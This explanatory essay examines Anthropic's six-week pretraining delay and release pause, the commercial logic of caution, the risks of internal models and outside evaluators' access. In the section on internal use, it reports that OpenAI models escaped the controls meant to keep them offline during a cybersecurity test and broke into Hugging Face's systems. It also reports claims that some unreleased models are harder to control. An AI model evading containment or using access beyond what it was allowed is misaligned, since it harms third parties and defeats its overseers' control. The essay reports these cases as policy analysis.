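On 30 November Amodei published an essay about slowing AI development, and reporters disagreed about what he had announced. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a paused release, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the pause and the delay as one event and mistakenly applied the six-week training delay to the release.

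Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described both, along with a delay inside the company.

| What Anthropic delayed | Its reason | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The filters that catch misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When they improve, with no date given |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Staff needed to continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given |
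| Pretraining of the next model | The company wanted better protection for the weights and better alignment | January, or later if progress is too slow |

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety incident or credible suspicion of one caused the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than it could then meet.

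The company made other changes during the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it was moving more than 100 extra employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. When a newly trained model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

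He said he was asking Congress for more than Anthropic was doing alone because one developer that ignores the danger puts the public at risk even when the others are careful. Anthropic had made the same argument for dropping its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed training although no promise required it to. It accepted a setback while its competitors were close, which counts against the view that competition always overrides caution.

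Tech Trenches was much less impressed, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for the training run and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready to start. The company had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause on general releases must have begun after that or covered only newer models.

The training delay is probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors on 26 October in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where false statements can get a company into legal trouble. Outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, were also working inside Anthropic by then and might be able to check later delays. The essay is less newsworthy because Anthropic had made the decision at least a month earlier.

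Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest AI model has only a small effect on the company's progress. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old pace. The company can still improve its existing models during the delay.

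Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's approach could succeed if a few months of extra work on each model is enough, but a six-week delay would make little difference if the problem takes decades to solve.

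### When the models are the core business

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic had no core business to protect, but models are now their core business. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News.

A company with that much to lose will not necessarily become more careful. When Google withheld its chatbot, people could still use its search engine. But Anthropic sells models, and it cannot protect that business by refusing to release them, because its customers would eventually buy a rival's.

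In the decision rule, the cost of waiting and the cost of a failure now both depend on the same business. Suppose that waiting would cost a company a share *w* of its core business, while a failure would cost it a share *s* with probability *p*. If we leave out the other terms, and waiting would remove the danger completely, the company releases when

*wV* > *psV*, or *w* > *ps*

The value of the business, *V*, cancels out, so a company worth $1 trillion would make the same choice as one worth $1 billion if the percentages below were the same for both. If waiting would lose 3 per cent of the business and a failure would lose 20 per cent, the company waits when the chance of failure is 30 per cent, because its expected loss from releasing is 6 per cent. It releases when the chance is 10 per cent, because the expected loss is only 2 per cent. If waiting only halved a 30 per cent chance of failure,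 the company would save 3 per cent by waiting and lose 3 per cent, so it would have no reason to prefer either waiting or releasing.

Growth therefore does not determine whether a lab becomes more cautious. That depends on which failures would drive customers away and how quickly a rival could lure them away. A lab should take great care over a model that could damage its customers' work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It has less reason to delay a release over harm to people who are not its customers, though a company with $81 billion from investors can pay far more in damages than a start-up can, which raises *k* in the rule.

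Part of Anthropic's delay fits this account well. Its model weights are among its most valuable possessions, and a thief who copied them could use the models without paying or following its rules. Better security protects both the public and the company's revenue. The work on alignment is better evidence of concern for other people, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

Public shareholders add pressure both to be cautious and to release products quickly. They could lose a great deal in a disaster and can sue over misleading statements, but they may also lose patience with a company that keeps delaying products. In its filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

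Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is not good evidence that investors wanted a delay. Tech Trenches notes that the company joined a group of widely used share indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy its shares. The effect of the essay is hard to separate from that of other news, as was the effect of Bard's mistake about a telescope. A better test will come if Anthropic has to choose between a long delay and good quarterly results.

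Both labs have asked for rules that would make it easier to be cautious. In an essay reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would stop careful labs from falling behind. In the decision rule, such standards would lower *W*, because rivals would have to wait too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that large labs can afford the lawyers such rules require and could use the rules to keep out newcomers. Both he and the labs have a commercial interest in the question.

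### Internal use and unequal access

A model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible, so a stricter rule about launches would not have prevented the attack.

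Internal models can be more dangerous than public ones in some ways, because they may not yet have had the safety training and review required for release, and because researchers use them on a larger scale. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents (copies of a model that can take actions) working on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. According to Exame, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones and might never be released. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk.

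Most laws on releasing models apply when a company launches one, so outsiders know little about what happens before then. OpenAI tried to address this in November by signing agreements with four evaluation groups, including METR and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will be able to examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. California had sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

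In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of Altman's September pledge to treat evaluators much like employees. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. The arrangement is much better than the few weeks of access that testers often get. Apollo can say when a refusal has limited its conclusions, but OpenAI can still decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

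Restricting a model also gives some organisations an advantage over others. Those that received Mythos Preview could use it to look for flaws in their systems before anyone else had access. A hospital or a small software company might have needed the help more, but would have been less likely to have contacts at Anthropic or the staff to use the model. A government that approves customers one at a time can also favour its friends, whether or not it intends to. Foreign organisations have particular reason to worry about this.

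Some of the benefits of restricted models reach people without access. If Microsoft uses one to fix a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals. The benefits of scientific and commercial uses spread less easily. A drug company with early access to a powerful model can patent what it discovers, and an AI lab can use its unreleased models to build the next ones. The longer a lab keeps its best models to itself, the further ahead its own researchers may get.
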